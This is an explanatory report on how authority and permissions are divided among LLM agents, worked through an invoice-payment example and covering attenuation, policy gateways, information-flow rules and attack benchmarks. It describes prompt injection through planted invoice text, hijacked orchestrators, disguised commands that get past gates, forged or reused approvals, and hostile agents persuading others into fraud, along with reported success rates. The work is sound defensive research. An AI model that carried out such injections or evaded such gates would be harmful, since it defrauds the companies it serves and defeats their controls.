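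*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) applies attenuation when one agent creates another. L3M is software for running agents, written at Amazon in Lean, a language in which programmers can also prove facts about their code. A person writes the first agent's grant, which is the list of what it may do. When an agent asks to create a child, L3M reads the parent's grant from a protected record and refuses the request if the child's grant would exceed it. The parent also lends the child some of its own allowance of model calls, and L3M refuses a loan larger than what the parent has left. Eisenach and colleagues proved that a child's grant never exceeds its parent's when the child is created, and that no agent can grant anything to itself.

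The ban on self-grants stops a hijacked orchestrator from adding payments to its own permissions, but the orchestrator may still hold many permissions. To create a payment agent under this rule, it must already have access to payments, so it could make them directly. Eisenach and colleagues assume that an attack on the model succeeds and that the model follows any instructions in the planted text. The orchestrator's grant then limits the damage, but only loosely if the grant has to cover all the orchestrator's workers.

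L3M also treats the right to send messages as a permission. By default, an agent can message the agents below it and those directly above it, but not its siblings. In the invoice company, the reader could not message the payment agent, which closes off one route for a planted instruction. This rule also sends everything through the orchestrator, which increases its influence.

### Three ways to equip the payment agent

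A company that wants a narrow orchestrator and a working payment agent has to get the permission to the payment agent by another route.

One solution is for a separate issuer, such as an administrator, to give the payment agent its permission directly, regardless of the orchestrator's own permissions. L3M allows this because a person can issue a new grant to an existing agent. An agent can also issue later grants, which L3M checks against the issuer's own grant. The issuer may be the worker's grandparent, so a worker can end up with a permission that its parent lacks. Claude Code partly supports this approach. Anthropic explains that an organisation's administrators can install definitions of workers, including the tools each may use, and that these override a user's definitions of the same name. Administrators can therefore restrict a worker's tools without the lead's involvement, though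 workers still draw most of their tools from the main conversation.

With a separate issuer, the orchestrator can still decide when to call the payment agent and what to tell it, but it can't widen that agent's permissions or create a second agent that has them. But the administrator has to know in advance what each worker will need, and a plan that calls for a new kind of worker has to wait for the administrator to approve it. The administrator can also make mistakes that L3M would otherwise prevent, because L3M's proof about the whole tree of agents doesn't cover grants that a person adds later.

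The company could instead give the orchestrator rights that it may pass on but not use. Hospital administrators do something similar when they authorise a surgeon to operate, though they may not operate themselves. Each agent would then have two sets of permissions, a set *U* that it may use and a set *G* that it may pass on. Attenuation becomes the requirement that

*U*child ∪ *G*child ⊆ *G*parent.

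The orchestrator would be able to pass on the "send transfers" permission but not use it, and it could let the payment agent use that permission without passing it on. The set of permissions that an agent can pass on still never grows. CodeBuddy's Delegate Mode works roughly like this.

This solution leaves the orchestrator with more power than the other two do. It can create a new worker, give it access to payments and write its instructions, so a hijacked orchestrator needs only one more step to send the money. The extra step still stops an orchestrator from drifting into work it should have delegated, and it puts a second agent in the log. That agent might also notice something wrong, but the orchestrator has written most of what it knows about the task.

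The remaining solution ties the grant to the user's request. The finance employee who asks for this week's invoices to be paid has permission to pay them, so the system can derive the payment agent's grant from the employee's permissions instead of the orchestrator's. The grant might cover transfers to suppliers already in the ledger, for amounts that match open orders, until Friday. The orchestrator would pass the grant to the payment agent but couldn't change it. This fits the test that Surapani and colleagues propose, which asks whether the right person authorised a specific action for the current task, something a valid credential alone doesn't show.

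Besanson's pseudocode can be read in the same way. It starts the chain with a single party, *p*₀, and adds each worker as the orchestrator calls it. If *p*₀ is the employee, the top orchestrator's permissions never enter the intersection, and the payment agent keeps its access. But an orchestrator one level down is itself a worker, so its lack of payment permission would still leave its own workers with none. SARC also covers requests that involve several people. If a purchase needs the requester, a manager and the finance department, all of them must have authorised it by default, but a designer can specify that any one of them is enough.

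Under a request-based grant, the orchestrator can choose only among the payments the request covers. It could pay a genuine invoice too early or leave one unpaid, but it couldn't send money to a new account. A separate issuer could also restrict the payment agent to known suppliers, but that restriction would have to suit every request the company might make. A request-based grant can be narrower because it only has to cover one request.

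The difficulty is writing the grant. "Pay this week's invoices" doesn't specify a maximum amount or define an open order. An orchestrator that filled in those details would be setting its own limits, so the user or separate software has to supply them. If separate software also issues and checks the grants, this solution is close to the third view, in which a gateway holds the authority.

### Rules that no worker can check

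The strongest version of this view removes the central agent altogether. Agents could take tasks from a shared list and write to one another directly, as workers in Claude Code's teams can, although in those teams a lead agent still draws up the list. In the invoice company, the reader would post each new invoice, the ledger agent would match it and mark it as payable, and the payment agent would pay every marked invoice. No agent could instruct all the others. But some rules apply to the task as a whole, and a team of equals has no obvious place to check them. Besanson therefore gives such teams a "virtual orchestrator", a component that holds all the rules and must be consulted before an agent takes any action that involves another agent. It does not own or plan the work.

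The need for such a component suggests an objection to narrow orchestrators too. Suppose the company has a rule that no single request may pay out more than 50,000 euros. The orchestrator splits the week's invoices among several payment agents, each of which sees only its own transfers. None of them can tell whether the total has passed the limit, so the orchestrator has to check. SARC makes this a general principle. If someone sets a rule at level *i* and the action takes place further down at level *j*, the check takes place at level

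*j*′ = max{*k* between *i* and *j* : level *k* has the information to apply the rule}.

Besanson chooses the deepest such level because it is closest to the action and has the most recent information. With the orchestrator at level 1 and the payment agents at level 2, the spending limit gives *j*′ = 1. If the rule is strict, the check must happen before the orchestrator sends out the work. The company relies on an orchestrator in this position to stop some tasks as well as assign them.

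The objection doesn't show that the orchestrator needs permission to pay. Checking a total requires access to the figures and the power to refuse payment, and an attacker who gained only those could delay payments but not make them. In SARC, the check is also ordinary code that runs outside the model, so a planted instruction can't override it. Besanson tested this enforcement on a simulated procurement task with 50 random seeds. SARC allowed no violations of strict rules when the checks were exact. When Besanson made the checks less accurate or made enforcement fail some of the time, the remaining violations increased with the size of those errors.

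The check also needs an accurate running total. If the total comes from the orchestrator's own notes, a false report from a worker could make it too low, and the code would approve a payment it should have blocked. The total has to come from the ledger or the bank, so either the orchestrator or the code around it needs permission to read those records. An orchestrator that enforces such rules may therefore need tools that read data, but it doesn't need tools that change anything.

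The company could instead let each payment agent read the running total. The rule would then apply at level 2, and enforcing it would no longer depend on the orchestrator, but every payment agent would need an extra permission. If the bank's payment service kept the total and enforced the limit, no agent would need to see the total.

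## The case for keeping authority in a gateway outside the agents

People who hold the third view want ordinary code, not a language model, to decide what the agents may do. At the invoice company, the orchestrator and the payment agent could request a transfer, but neither would have the credentials for the company's bank account.

The main argument for this view is that instructions can't reliably restrain a language model. The company could tell the payment agent never to pay an account that isn't in the ledger, and the agent would usually comply. Surapani and colleagues agree that training models to resist planted instructions is useful because it reduces bad requests, but they argue that a prompt can't enforce a rule. A model complies only with some probability, nobody can prove that it will comply no matter what it reads, and it leaves no evidence that it applied the rule. They also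 point out that developers train agents on measurable proxies for what they want, and that some agents learn to score well on the proxy while defeating its purpose.

Jing (2026), in *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, tested how well a prompt works as a barrier. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra all received the same instruction to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model then ruled on 150 proposed computer operations five times. The models let 78.1% of openly dangerous operations and 94.7% of disguised ones go ahead. Their rulings were also inconsistent, with the five runs of a case agreeing only 48.7% to 71.3% of the time.

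These figures overstate the danger for a company with staff available to answer confirmation requests. Jing counted a request for confirmation as permission, on the assumption that an unattended or hijacked agent would approve its own request. GPT-6 Astra therefore appears to have permitted every dangerous operation, although it asked for confirmation in about a third of all its answers.

### How gateways work in ordinary software

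Engineers developed most of this design for microservices, small programs that each do one job and call one another over a network. Each program offers the others a fixed list of operations, called an application programming interface (API). Requests from outside usually enter through an API gateway. NIST, the US standards agency, describes the API gateway and the service mesh as two ways to package features such as access control and monitoring for these systems. A service mesh is a layer of infrastructure that connects the programs and applies rules to the calls between them.

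*Guidelines for API Protection for Cloud-Native Systems* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2025) recommends that the gateway at the edge of the system identify both the user and the program making the call, limit the number of requests, and check that each field of a request has an acceptable value. For example, an amount might have to be positive and below 2 million. The gateway queries a separate authorisation system to find out whether this user may perform this operation on this object, then enforces the answer. Engineers often call the part that makes the decision a policy engine.

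A gateway can't check requests that don't pass through it. An attacker who has broken into one program behind the gateway may be able to call the others directly. Google therefore built its own infrastructure, BeyondProd, so that no program trusts another merely because both are inside the network. NIST's *Attribute-based Access Control for Microservices-based Applications Using a Service Mesh* (2021) likewise requires every interaction to depend on the identity of the user, service or device, wherever the request comes from.

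OWASP's guide, *Microservices security*, recommends coarse checks at the edge and finer ones in each service. A gateway that holds every rule becomes hard to manage as roles and rules multiply, and the team that runs it is usually not the team that develops the services. INNOQ's *What's Wrong with the Current OWASP Microservice Security Cheat Sheet?* (2025) objects to a newer version of the guide, which calls checks at the edge "useful but fundamentally limited". The INNOQ article argues that the value of these checks depends on what the gateway can do and what the service needs, though it considers layered checks generally sound.

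A service that checks a request again after the gateway has to know which user the request is for. OWASP recommends that a trusted issuer at the edge sign a statement of the user's identity. Later services can verify the statement, and altering it invalidates the signature. Netflix calls its version a Passport. The gateway could instead pass on the token the user presented, but an outsider could use that token if it leaked. The calling program could also state the user's identity itself, but a compromised program could then name anyone.

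Google uses a short-lived ticket. When a program that serves users asks a storage service for someone's data, the storage service checks that:

- the calling program has a valid certificate
- that program may make such requests and present tickets
- the ticket is valid
- the user named in the ticket may see the data

If any check fails, the service refuses the request. In a longer chain, each program checks the incoming call and forwards the ticket along with its own. The invoice company could use the same method to pass the finance employee's identity through the orchestrator and the payment agent to the payment service. That service would check the employee and the payment agent, so the orchestrator would not need its own payment permission, which strict attenuation would require.

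Gateways also have a well-known weakness called the confused deputy problem. A gateway often exchanges one credential for another because the system it calls expects a different kind. If it holds credentials for many callers, one caller may trick it into using another's. Chandramouli and Butcher call this one of the biggest risks of exchanging credentials. Their remedies are stricter checks before anyone can use a credential, or separate gateways that each hold only one, ideally with a gateway for each application. If one gateway instead held a single all-powerful credential for the company's email, ledger and bank, one successful trick could expose all three.

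### What carries over to an orchestrator

Checks at every step, signed identities and separate credentials work as well for agents as for microservices, but a caller's identity reveals less about an agent than about a microservice. Google's certificates show that a caller is running reviewed code on a verified machine, and programmers have written that code to make certain requests for certain reasons. A certificate for an orchestrator could show which model and which standing instructions are running, but its next request would still depend on how it interpreted the text it had read. An orchestrator that matches its certificate can therefore still carry out instructions that a thief has written into an invoice.

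The user's ticket doesn't solve this problem. Surapani and colleagues describe a user who asks an orchestrator only to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a request to make a payment. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance worker without mentioning that the task was read-only. The worker presents a valid credential, and the service makes the payment. If the user is allowed to make payments, a ticket in the user's name would pass all of Google's checks. To catch the error, the service would also have to check what the user had asked for and whether untrusted text had prompted the request.

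Surapani and colleagues find the same gap in the access controls that Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer for agents. Those controls can verify that an agent is allowed to call an API, but not that a particular call serves the user's task.

A check's position affects how much information it can use and how easily an agent can bypass it. Software next to the model has access to the task and the plan, but an agent may find a route to the tool that avoids it. The bank's payment service is much harder to avoid, but it may receive only a credential and a transfer. Surapani and colleagues therefore recommend several layers. Software near the model removes tools that the task clearly doesn't need, a wrapper around each tool checks the details of the call, a gateway applies the rules for the resource, and the service confirms the final operation. A sandbox, which confines a program to certain files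 and network connections, limits the damage to the machine itself.

### One payment, step by step

The following system applies Jing's design to the invoice company. Suppose the orchestrator wants to pay an invoice for 9,400 euros.

**Typed request.** The orchestrator can't send the gateway a sentence such as "supplier confirmed, please pay". It has to fill in a form with fixed fields, each of which accepts only one kind of value:

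```
operation:  transfer
supplier:   S-118
account:    X
amount:     9400.00 EUR
order:      PO-2207
```

The gateway takes the finance employee's identity from the signed ticket, not from the orchestrator. The policy engine then looks up the order in the ledger. It checks that the order is still open, that the amount matches, that X is the supplier's account on file, and that the employee may approve a payment of this size. It also checks that the total for the employee's request stays below 50,000 euros. It returns "allow", "deny" or "ask". "Ask" refers the payment to a person, and if nobody replies in time, the gateway refuses it.

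**Approval.** If the answer is allow, the gateway computes a hash of the request, which is a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint. Changing even one digit of the account number produces a different hash. The approval is a pair

(*n*, *H*(*r*)),

where *r* is the approved request, *H*(*r*) is its hash and *n* is a number that the gateway has never used before.

A separate program, the executor, holds the bank credential. Before it sends a transfer *r*′, it recomputes the hash and proceeds only if *H*(*r*′) = *H*(*r*) and nobody has used *n*. It then marks *n* as used and sends the money.

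The system records the request, the decision, the approval number and the bank's receipt in a log that the agents can't edit. A separate auditing program reads the log on a schedule and reports anything unresolved, such as an approved payment without a receipt.

If someone changes the account after the approval, the hashes no longer match. If the orchestrator submits the same approval twice, the executor detects that *n* has already been used. Jing added both protections after tests showed they were needed. An early version tied the approval to the description of an action but not to the file that would run, so an agent could get one file approved and run another. Another version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse approvals. The system blocked all of them once each approval could be used only once.

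The gateway's policy decision would block the payment described in the hidden line of the supplier's invoice, because the thief's account isn't the one on file. But if the orchestrator could first get the ledger agent to replace the supplier's bank details with the thief's, the payment would match the records and the gateway would allow it. The gateway therefore has to control changes to the ledger as strictly as it controls transfers.

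### What the gate stopped in Jing's tests

Jing, an independent researcher, built the original system for agents that run commands and change files on a Windows computer. It has a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor, and consists of 1,635 lines of code and 17 rules. Jing assumes that the planner is trying to do harm or that an attacker has hijacked it. The planner can send the gate anything, but it can't alter the gate, the rules or the log.

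The benchmark has 313 cases:

- 54 normal tasks
- 74 openly dangerous operations
- 122 attempts to get a forbidden operation past the gate by disguising it
- 31 attempts to tamper with an approved action or to forge or reuse an approval
- 32 faults, such as a missing rule file

Jing tested eight variants of the system on these cases, starting with direct execution, with nothing between the agent and the computer. The main measure is the attack success rate on 117 disguised operations, after excluding five that could not have run on any variant. The table shows five of the variants.

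| Variant | Disguised attacks that succeeded | Normal tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 115 of 117 (98.3%) | 0 of 54 |
| Simple gate that checks the text of commands | 51 of 117 (43.6%) | 0 of 54 |
| Full architecture | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 0 of 54 |
| Full architecture, with a check of the file just before it runs | 36 of 117 (30.8%) | 0 of 54 |
| The same, with an operating-system sandbox | 9 of 117 (7.7%) | 6 of 54 (11.1%) |

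The simple gate stopped 64 attacks that succeeded under direct execution. The rest of the architecture, including typed requests, approvals and the audit, stopped only 15 more. The sandbox then stopped 27 of the remaining 36. Jing emphasises that much of the final reduction came from the sandbox and not from the separation of roles. The extra file check made no difference to disguised attacks, but it raised the number of blocked attacks on approvals from 19 to 28 out of 31.

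The 7.7% figure is an estimate, because Jing predicted which operations the sandbox would refuse instead of running every case. Jing later ran 94 of the attacks against the real sandbox, and 5 of the 66 that gave a usable result took effect (7.6%). The two rates are almost the same, but the five attacks that took effect were all different from the five Jing had predicted. Comparing results with the sandbox on and off gives better evidence of its value. Of 88 attacks tried both ways, 45 ran only when it was off.

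The sandbox also caused all six refusals of normal tasks. The gate allowed agents to write in more folders than the sandbox did, so the sandbox blocked some tasks that the gate had approved. A company could reduce these refusals by giving both the same list of allowed folders.

By comparison, Claude Opus 5 with only a prompt let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks and failed to carry out 1 of 30 normal tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash let through 56 attacks and GPT-6 Astra all 59, and both carried out every normal task. The comparison is rough because the models and the gate faced different samples of cases, but the difference in the number of attacks let through is far too large for the samples to explain. The gate used no tokens, while the models cost an average of $0.22 per decision.

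These results apply only partly to the invoice company. An operating system can stop a program from deleting a file, but it can't tell a correct bank transfer from a wrong one, so the layer that stopped most of the remaining attacks has no direct equivalent for payments. Limits at the bank would come closest. However, a transfer form with five fields should give an attacker less opportunity to disguise a request than a command line does. Jing's tests don't establish how much less, because the variant that accepted only typed requests let through 4 of 18 attacks, too small a sample for a firm conclusion.

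Jing did not test collusion between agents. Every case began with a single proposed action, so the results don't show what would happen if an orchestrator split a forbidden task into harmless requests from several workers. Jing also found a problem that would affect any system with many agents. When two processes wrote to the log at the same time, 9.66% of the records disappeared, and with eight processes, 31.32% did. Making the processes take turns prevented the losses but made each write take about 4.5 times as long.

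### Rules that follow information between agents

A gate that checks only the final request misses what led the orchestrator to make it. Ji and colleagues address this with SEAgent, a system that uses mandatory access control, meaning central rules that apply to every agent and that no agent can waive. For each user request, SEAgent builds a graph of the user, agents, tools and databases, adding an arrow whenever information passes from one to another. Before a tool call runs, SEAgent compares the path that led to it with a list of forbidden patterns.

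The patterns refer to labels, not to particular tools. Each tool's labels describe what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the operation is, whether its output is trustworthy, and whether that output is private. One of the rules denies any path of the form

unchecked external source → … → sensitive tool that writes or executes.

In the invoice company, the dangerous path would be

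invoice → invoice reader → orchestrator → payment agent → transfer.

SEAgent counts the orchestrator's message to the payment agent as part of this path, even though the orchestrator made no tool call. It can therefore restrict an orchestrator's influence as well as its permissions, whereas a rule about the final request can't restrict that influence.

The same rule would block every legitimate payment, because each one begins with an invoice from outside. The company could have SEAgent ask a person instead of refusing, but someone would then have to approve every invoice. It could label suppliers' documents as trusted, but that would remove the protection against planted instructions. The graph shows that information from the invoice reached the payment agent, but not which values came from it. SEAgent therefore can't distinguish a payment to the account in the ledger from a payment to an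 account named in the invoice, whereas CaMeL can because it records where values came from. The company would need a rule that compares the account in the transfer with a list of approved ones.

On the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an undefended agent and never against SEAgent. None succeeded against SEAgent on a second benchmark, InjecAgent, either. In a separate test of ordinary tasks, SEAgent raised no false alarms on tasks that needed one or two tools and two on tasks that needed three or more, a rate of 5.13%. Both occurred when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, but anyone can edit most of its articles, so an attacker could plant instructions there that SEAgent would trust.

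The evidence for hierarchies of agents is thinner. Ji and colleagues had no large benchmark for attacks that pass from one agent to another, so they relied on case studies. In one, a malicious search agent asked a smart-lock agent to open the front door, and SEAgent blocked the request. They also ran SEAgent on simulated travel and mortgage tasks with several agents, but without labels or enforced rules. Those runs measured only speed, cost and completed work. They suggest that checking the rules takes less than 0.006 seconds on average.

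SEAgent also allows any action that matches none of its rules. Its perfect scores therefore depend on the rules covering every attack in the benchmarks, and a new kind of attack could pass unnoticed. INNOQ blames this "accept by default" behaviour for many failures of access control in ordinary software. A payment gateway can avoid the problem by refusing every transfer that no rule explicitly allows.

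### A new concentration of authority

The most obvious objection is that authority is still concentrated, but in the gateway instead of the orchestrator. If every transfer, ledger edit and email has to pass through one component, an attacker who controls that component may not need to control any agents. Chandramouli and Butcher list other disadvantages of a central gateway. If it fails, everything behind it stops. One team's faulty settings can bring it down for all the others, and precautions against this slow every change. In return, the company gets a single place to monitor and audit.

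A company can divide the gateway to limit these risks. It can check identity centrally and leave more specific rules to each application, or it can give each application its own gateway. The invoice company might have one for the bank and another for the ledger, so that a fault in the ledger's rules would not directly expose the bank credential. It would also have to prevent anyone from bypassing the gateways. Chandramouli and Butcher suggest that services accept only calls that come from the gateway or carry proof that the gateway has handled them.

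Dividing the work between a gate and an executor also helps, but less than it might appear. The gate can approve a transfer but not send it, and the executor can send one only with an approval. An attacker who took over the gate could still approve a fraudulent transfer, and the executor would send it. The gate would then have the same kind of authority as an orchestrator with no permissions. The bank would need its own limits to stop the payment.

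A gateway is a safer place for authority than an orchestrator because it reads a few typed fields and applies fixed rules, so a planted sentence can't change how it decides. It can also be small enough for people to test thoroughly, and Jing's results show why they should. The benchmark exposed four defects in the system that Jing hadn't found by reviewing the design. One of them made the gate refuse every request of two kinds, which looked like strictness in the overall results. When Jing deliberately broke parts of the system, it refused to proceed in only 87.5% of cases.

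Moving authority to a gateway also gives power to whoever writes its rules. An orchestrator that could edit them would regain all the authority the gateway had taken from it. Jing kept the rules outside the planner's reach and stored their hashes separately to make any change detectable. Language models can also influence the gateway's decisions indirectly. For SEAgent, Ji and colleagues had a model propose labels for each tool, which people then corrected. If they missed a mistake, SEAgent would apply the wrong label every time. A user who receives a warning from SEAgent can also permanently allow the pattern that triggered it, so one careless answer can create a lasting exception.

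### Permitted but unwise actions

A gateway also can't determine whether a permitted action is a good idea. Suppose a supplier delivers broken machines and a manager agrees by email that the company won't pay for them. The order is still open in the ledger, the amount matches and the account is correct, so the gateway would allow the payment. An orchestrator that had read the email might withhold it.

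A gateway can also miss a leak that takes two permitted steps. Surapani and colleagues give the example of reading a sensitive file and then sending an email. A gateway can enforce rules about sequences, as SEAgent does, but somebody has to anticipate each sequence.

Supporters of gateways can accept this objection and keep their view, because the orchestrator still uses its judgement to decide what to propose within the limits a gateway sets. Jing suggests having a language model assess the context while fixed rules override it on anything they can specify, but did not test this. If the model could only refuse or delay actions that the rules allow, an attacker who fooled it still could not get a prohibited action through. Surapani and colleagues similarly propose using risk estimates to decide which permitted actions need a person's approval, but never to override a ban.

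How much authority the orchestrator keeps therefore depends on how narrow the gateway's rules are. If the gateway only requires each transfer to be below 10,000 euros, a hijacked orchestrator can send 9,999 euros to any account, any number of times. Rules that require an open order and payment to the account on file leave the orchestrator about as little choice as a grant tied to the user's request.

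## How planners and executors fail differently

The invoice company's agents can do harm in three ways. They can make an ordinary error, such as matching an invoice to the wrong order. They can comply with a harmful request, perhaps from an employee who wants to pay a company that doesn't exist. Or an attacker can compromise an agent by changing its instructions or planting text in what it reads. An agent that rarely makes errors may still comply with harmful requests, so comparing planners with executors can give different results for each kind of failure.

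Most experiments comparing the two roles date from 2025 and used models that newer ones have surpassed. The exact rates from these experiments are a poor guide to current systems, but the results help explain why each role fails.

### Ordinary errors

*PEAR* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested planners and executors on 84 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark. The planner can look up data before writing the steps and replan after seeing the executor's results.

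The most direct comparison has two models swap the roles of planner and executor. GPT-5-mini and the weaker GPT-5-nano completed 71.8% of the tasks when GPT-5-mini planned and 48.7% when GPT-5-nano did. The gap was smaller for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, which completed 40.8% when the newer model planned and 33.8% when it executed. For DeepSeek's R1 and V3, which are closer in ability, which model planned made little difference (75.0% with R1 and 78.1% with V3).

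Dong and colleagues conclude that a weak planner does more damage than a weak executor, and that a stronger executor can't make up for it. GPT-5-nano did better when it held both roles (57.7%) than when it planned for the stronger GPT-5-mini. But weak executors also hurt performance. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 64.4% of the tasks when it held both roles. Completion fell by 24 points when the older model took over as executor, and by 31 when it took over as planner.

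The experiment's design probably made planning errors worse. The instructions required the executor to carry out every step exactly in order, so it had little freedom to correct a bad plan. If a plan named the wrong supplier, a payment agent with the same instructions would pay that supplier, even if the agent could see the mistake.

Memory, meaning a record of the earlier steps in the same task, also mattered more for the planner. With GPT-5 planning and GPT-5-mini executing, the system completed 69.5% of the tasks without memory and 86.6% when only the planner had it. Across nine pairs of models, giving the planner memory raised the result by 11 to 34 points. Giving the executor memory too changed little for the GPT and DeepSeek pairs, but it added about 10 points for both pairs in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was the planner. Dong and colleagues did not test giving memory to the executor alone.

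These results suggest that a company should give its orchestrator the better model and a full record of the run, neither of which gives it permission to act. The planner in these tests could read data but could not change anything, so the results don't show whether it would have done better with permission to repair mistakes itself.

Another way to study ordinary errors is to read the logs of runs that went wrong. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, drew up a list of 14 kinds of failure from 150 runs, with expert annotators who largely agreed on how to label them. A language model then applied the labels to more than 1,600 runs from seven software frameworks. The 14 kinds fall into three groups:

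- **System design issues**, such as ignoring the task, repeating steps or not recognising when to stop
- **Misalignment between agents**, such as failing to ask for clarification or ignoring what another agent reported
- **Task verification**, such as finishing too early or accepting a wrong result

According to *multi agent systems fail like organizations*, a summary of the study, design issues make up 44.2% of the failures, misalignment 32.3% and verification 23.5%. The shares vary somewhat between versions of the study. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) quotes 41.8%, 36.9% and 21.3%, respectively.

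The groups classify failures by what went wrong rather than by which role caused them, so the shares can't show whether planners or executors do more harm. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) also points out that a failure can start in one stage of a run and spread to later ones. A bad plan may therefore first become visible as a bad result. Still, the list includes failures in deciding when the work is finished and whether the result is acceptable, and an orchestrator is usually responsible for both decisions. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), a later taxonomy for agents that keep private information, adds failures of delegation, such as not discovering a worker's capability. This could happen at the invoice company if the orchestrator never learned that the reader can handle scanned documents.

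A count of failures also doesn't measure how much harm each one does. If an orchestrator stops after nine of ten invoices, one supplier has to wait, but if a payment agent repeats a step, it pays a supplier twice. The planner may cause more of the failures while the executor's permissions determine how much harm they do.

### Attacks on the planner and on the executor

Dong and colleagues paired each of the 84 ordinary tasks with ten harmful goals, such as changing a bank account password, and ten goals that involved leaking private data. This produced 1,680 attacked tasks. They inserted the attacker's text at five points, three in the messages between the agents and two in the agents' system prompts, which are their standing instructions. The table shows how often attacks with harmful goals succeeded.

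| Where the attacker's text appears | Agent that reads it | GPT models | Gemini models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's first input | Planner | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| The planner's message to the executor | Executor | 60.6% | 85.4% |
| The executor's report to the planner | Planner | 76.1% | 77.9% |
| The planner's system prompt | Planner | 84.4% | 85.2% |
| The executor's system prompt | Executor | 70.9% | 85.2% |

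In the GPT results, every attack that reached the planner did better than every attack that reached the executor. The benchmark calls text in the executor's report an attack at the "executor end", but that text works on the planner, which reads the report and replans. Dong and colleagues suggest that a misled planner distorts the whole division of the task, while a misled executor usually corrupts only one part.

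However, the GPT planner ran on GPT-5-mini and the executor on GPT-5-nano, so the difference between the roles may partly be a difference between the models. The Gemini tests are a fairer comparison because Gemini 2.5 Flash held both roles. In those tests, system-prompt attacks succeeded 85.20% of the time against the planner and 85.18% against the executor. The message attack on the planner's first input succeeded only about 3 percentage points more often than the one on the executor, and the attack in the executor's report succeeded less often than either.

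The Gemini roles did differ when the goal was to leak private data. Changing the planner's system prompt succeeded 76.8% of the time, compared with 63.2% for the executor's. The evidence therefore suggests that planners are the more useful target, but the size of the difference varies with the models and the attacker's goal.

Most of these attacks also assume an intruder who is already inside the system. A thief who sends the company an invoice can't write in the orchestrator's system prompt, and can reach the orchestrator only through the invoice reader's report. The closest attack in the table to this one is the attack in the executor's report, which succeeded about three times in four with both model families.

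The planner's instructions also barred it from calling the tools that transfer money or change records, so every harmful transfer went through the executor. The high success rates show that attacking a planner can work well even when it lacks those permissions. Dong and colleagues did not run the same attacks on a planner that could send money itself, so their results don't show whether the missing permissions made a difference.

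*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) measured influence more directly. Its benchmark, BAD-ACTS, has 238 harmful actions in five simulated workplaces. In each test, one hostile agent, while appearing to do its normal job, had to persuade another agent to take a harmful action, such as sending a fraudulent message. The table compares a hostile orchestrator with other hostile agents in three of the workplaces.

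| Agent the attacker has to persuade | Success of a hostile orchestrator | Success of other hostile agents |
|---|---|---|
| Travel agency: messaging agent | 77% | 35% to 54% |
| Travel agency: ticketing agent | 36% | 27% |
| Newspaper: writer | 68% | 18% to 41% |
| Newspaper: image generator | 55% | 0% to 64% |
| Software company: programmer | 83% | 6% to 28% |

Nöther and colleagues think orchestrators persuade well because the other agents expect them to delegate. A dangerous request from a weather agent is more surprising than one from an orchestrator. The newspaper results fit this explanation. Only the editor, which normally gives the image generator its work, was better than the chief editor at persuading it.

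Who can write to whom accounts for some of the gap. At the software company, workers can write only to the chief executive, so a hostile tester has to get a harmful request past the chief executive before the programmer sees it. At the travel agency, every agent can write to every other. The orchestrator still had an advantage, but a smaller one, and the ticketing agent resisted the orchestrator most of the time. A company could therefore reduce an orchestrator's influence by making workers more sceptical, without changing anyone's tools.

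Agents lower in the hierarchy also influenced those above them. A hostile writer got the newspaper's editors to take the harmful action in 94% of cases, slightly more often than a hostile chief editor did (88%).

The percentages for each role are less precise than they appear. The tables do not identify which model produced the results, and some cells probably cover only two or three actions, since they show rates such as 0%, 50% and 67%. Among the newspaper agents, only the hostile chief editor's instructions called the harmful goal its "main priority". Across all the workplaces, at least one hostile agent succeeded in 75.5% of cases with GPT-4.1 and 40.1% with Qwen3, so the choice of model matters at least as much as many differences between roles.

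Compromising another agent can do more damage than compromising the planner. *Train Locally, Learn Together* (2026) replaced individual agents with a copy of the same model that lacked safety training, then measured how often the system gave harmful answers. In a hierarchy, the most damaging agent to replace was the synthesizer, which combines the others' work. In a chain, it was the solver. When the harm lies in the final answer, the agent that writes the answer matters most. By the same reasoning, the payment agent may be the worst one to compromise when the harm is a payment. Many orchestrators both plan and combine results, which gives an attacker two reasons to target them.

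An attacker can also mislead a planner without taking over any agent. *Misleading the Planner through Deceptive Resumes* (2026) demonstrates one way to do this, which is to give a worker a false description. Shielding the planner helps against some attacks, and Mallick and colleagues' results with 2026 models suggest that it still does.

### Requests the agents should refuse

An attacker who plants text has to get agents to do something their user doesn't want, but a malicious user can simply ask, and then the main protection is that some agent refuses. In *Exposing Weak Links in Multi-Agent Systems under Adversarial Prompting*, Arora, Joel and colleagues (2025) built a test framework, SafeAgents, to find out which agent refuses. They compared five ways of organising a team, mostly with GPT-4o agents, on four benchmarks. AgentHarm consists of openly harmful requests, SafeArena of harmful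 tasks on copies of real websites, and RedCode of dangerous code. ASB is closer to a planted-text attack because it adds malicious instructions to an innocent request.

A measure called DHARMA locates the refusals. For each run, a language model (GPT-4.1 in the main tests) reads the log and answers a series of questions:

1. Did the planner refuse or give a warning? If so, did the run stop, or did the other agents ignore the planner?
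2. If the planner didn't object, did it produce a usable plan?
3. Once work began, did a worker refuse or give a warning? If so, did the run stop, or did the others carry on?
4. If nobody objected, the measure records an "unmitigated execution", even if the agents then failed to complete the harmful task.

Arora and colleagues applied this to three frameworks with a central orchestrator: Magentic-One, LangGraph and OpenAI Agents. They also repeated the test with Qwen3 30B, a smaller model. These are the results for AgentHarm, with technical errors and ignored warnings left out:

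| Framework and model | Planner stopped the run | Worker stopped the run | Nobody objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One, GPT-4o | 3% | 52% | 27% |
| LangGraph, GPT-4o | 79% | 5% | 16% |
| OpenAI Agents, GPT-4o | 87% | 2% | 8% |
| Magentic-One, Qwen3 | 0% | 82% | 16% |
| LangGraph, Qwen3 | 43% | 38% | 15% |
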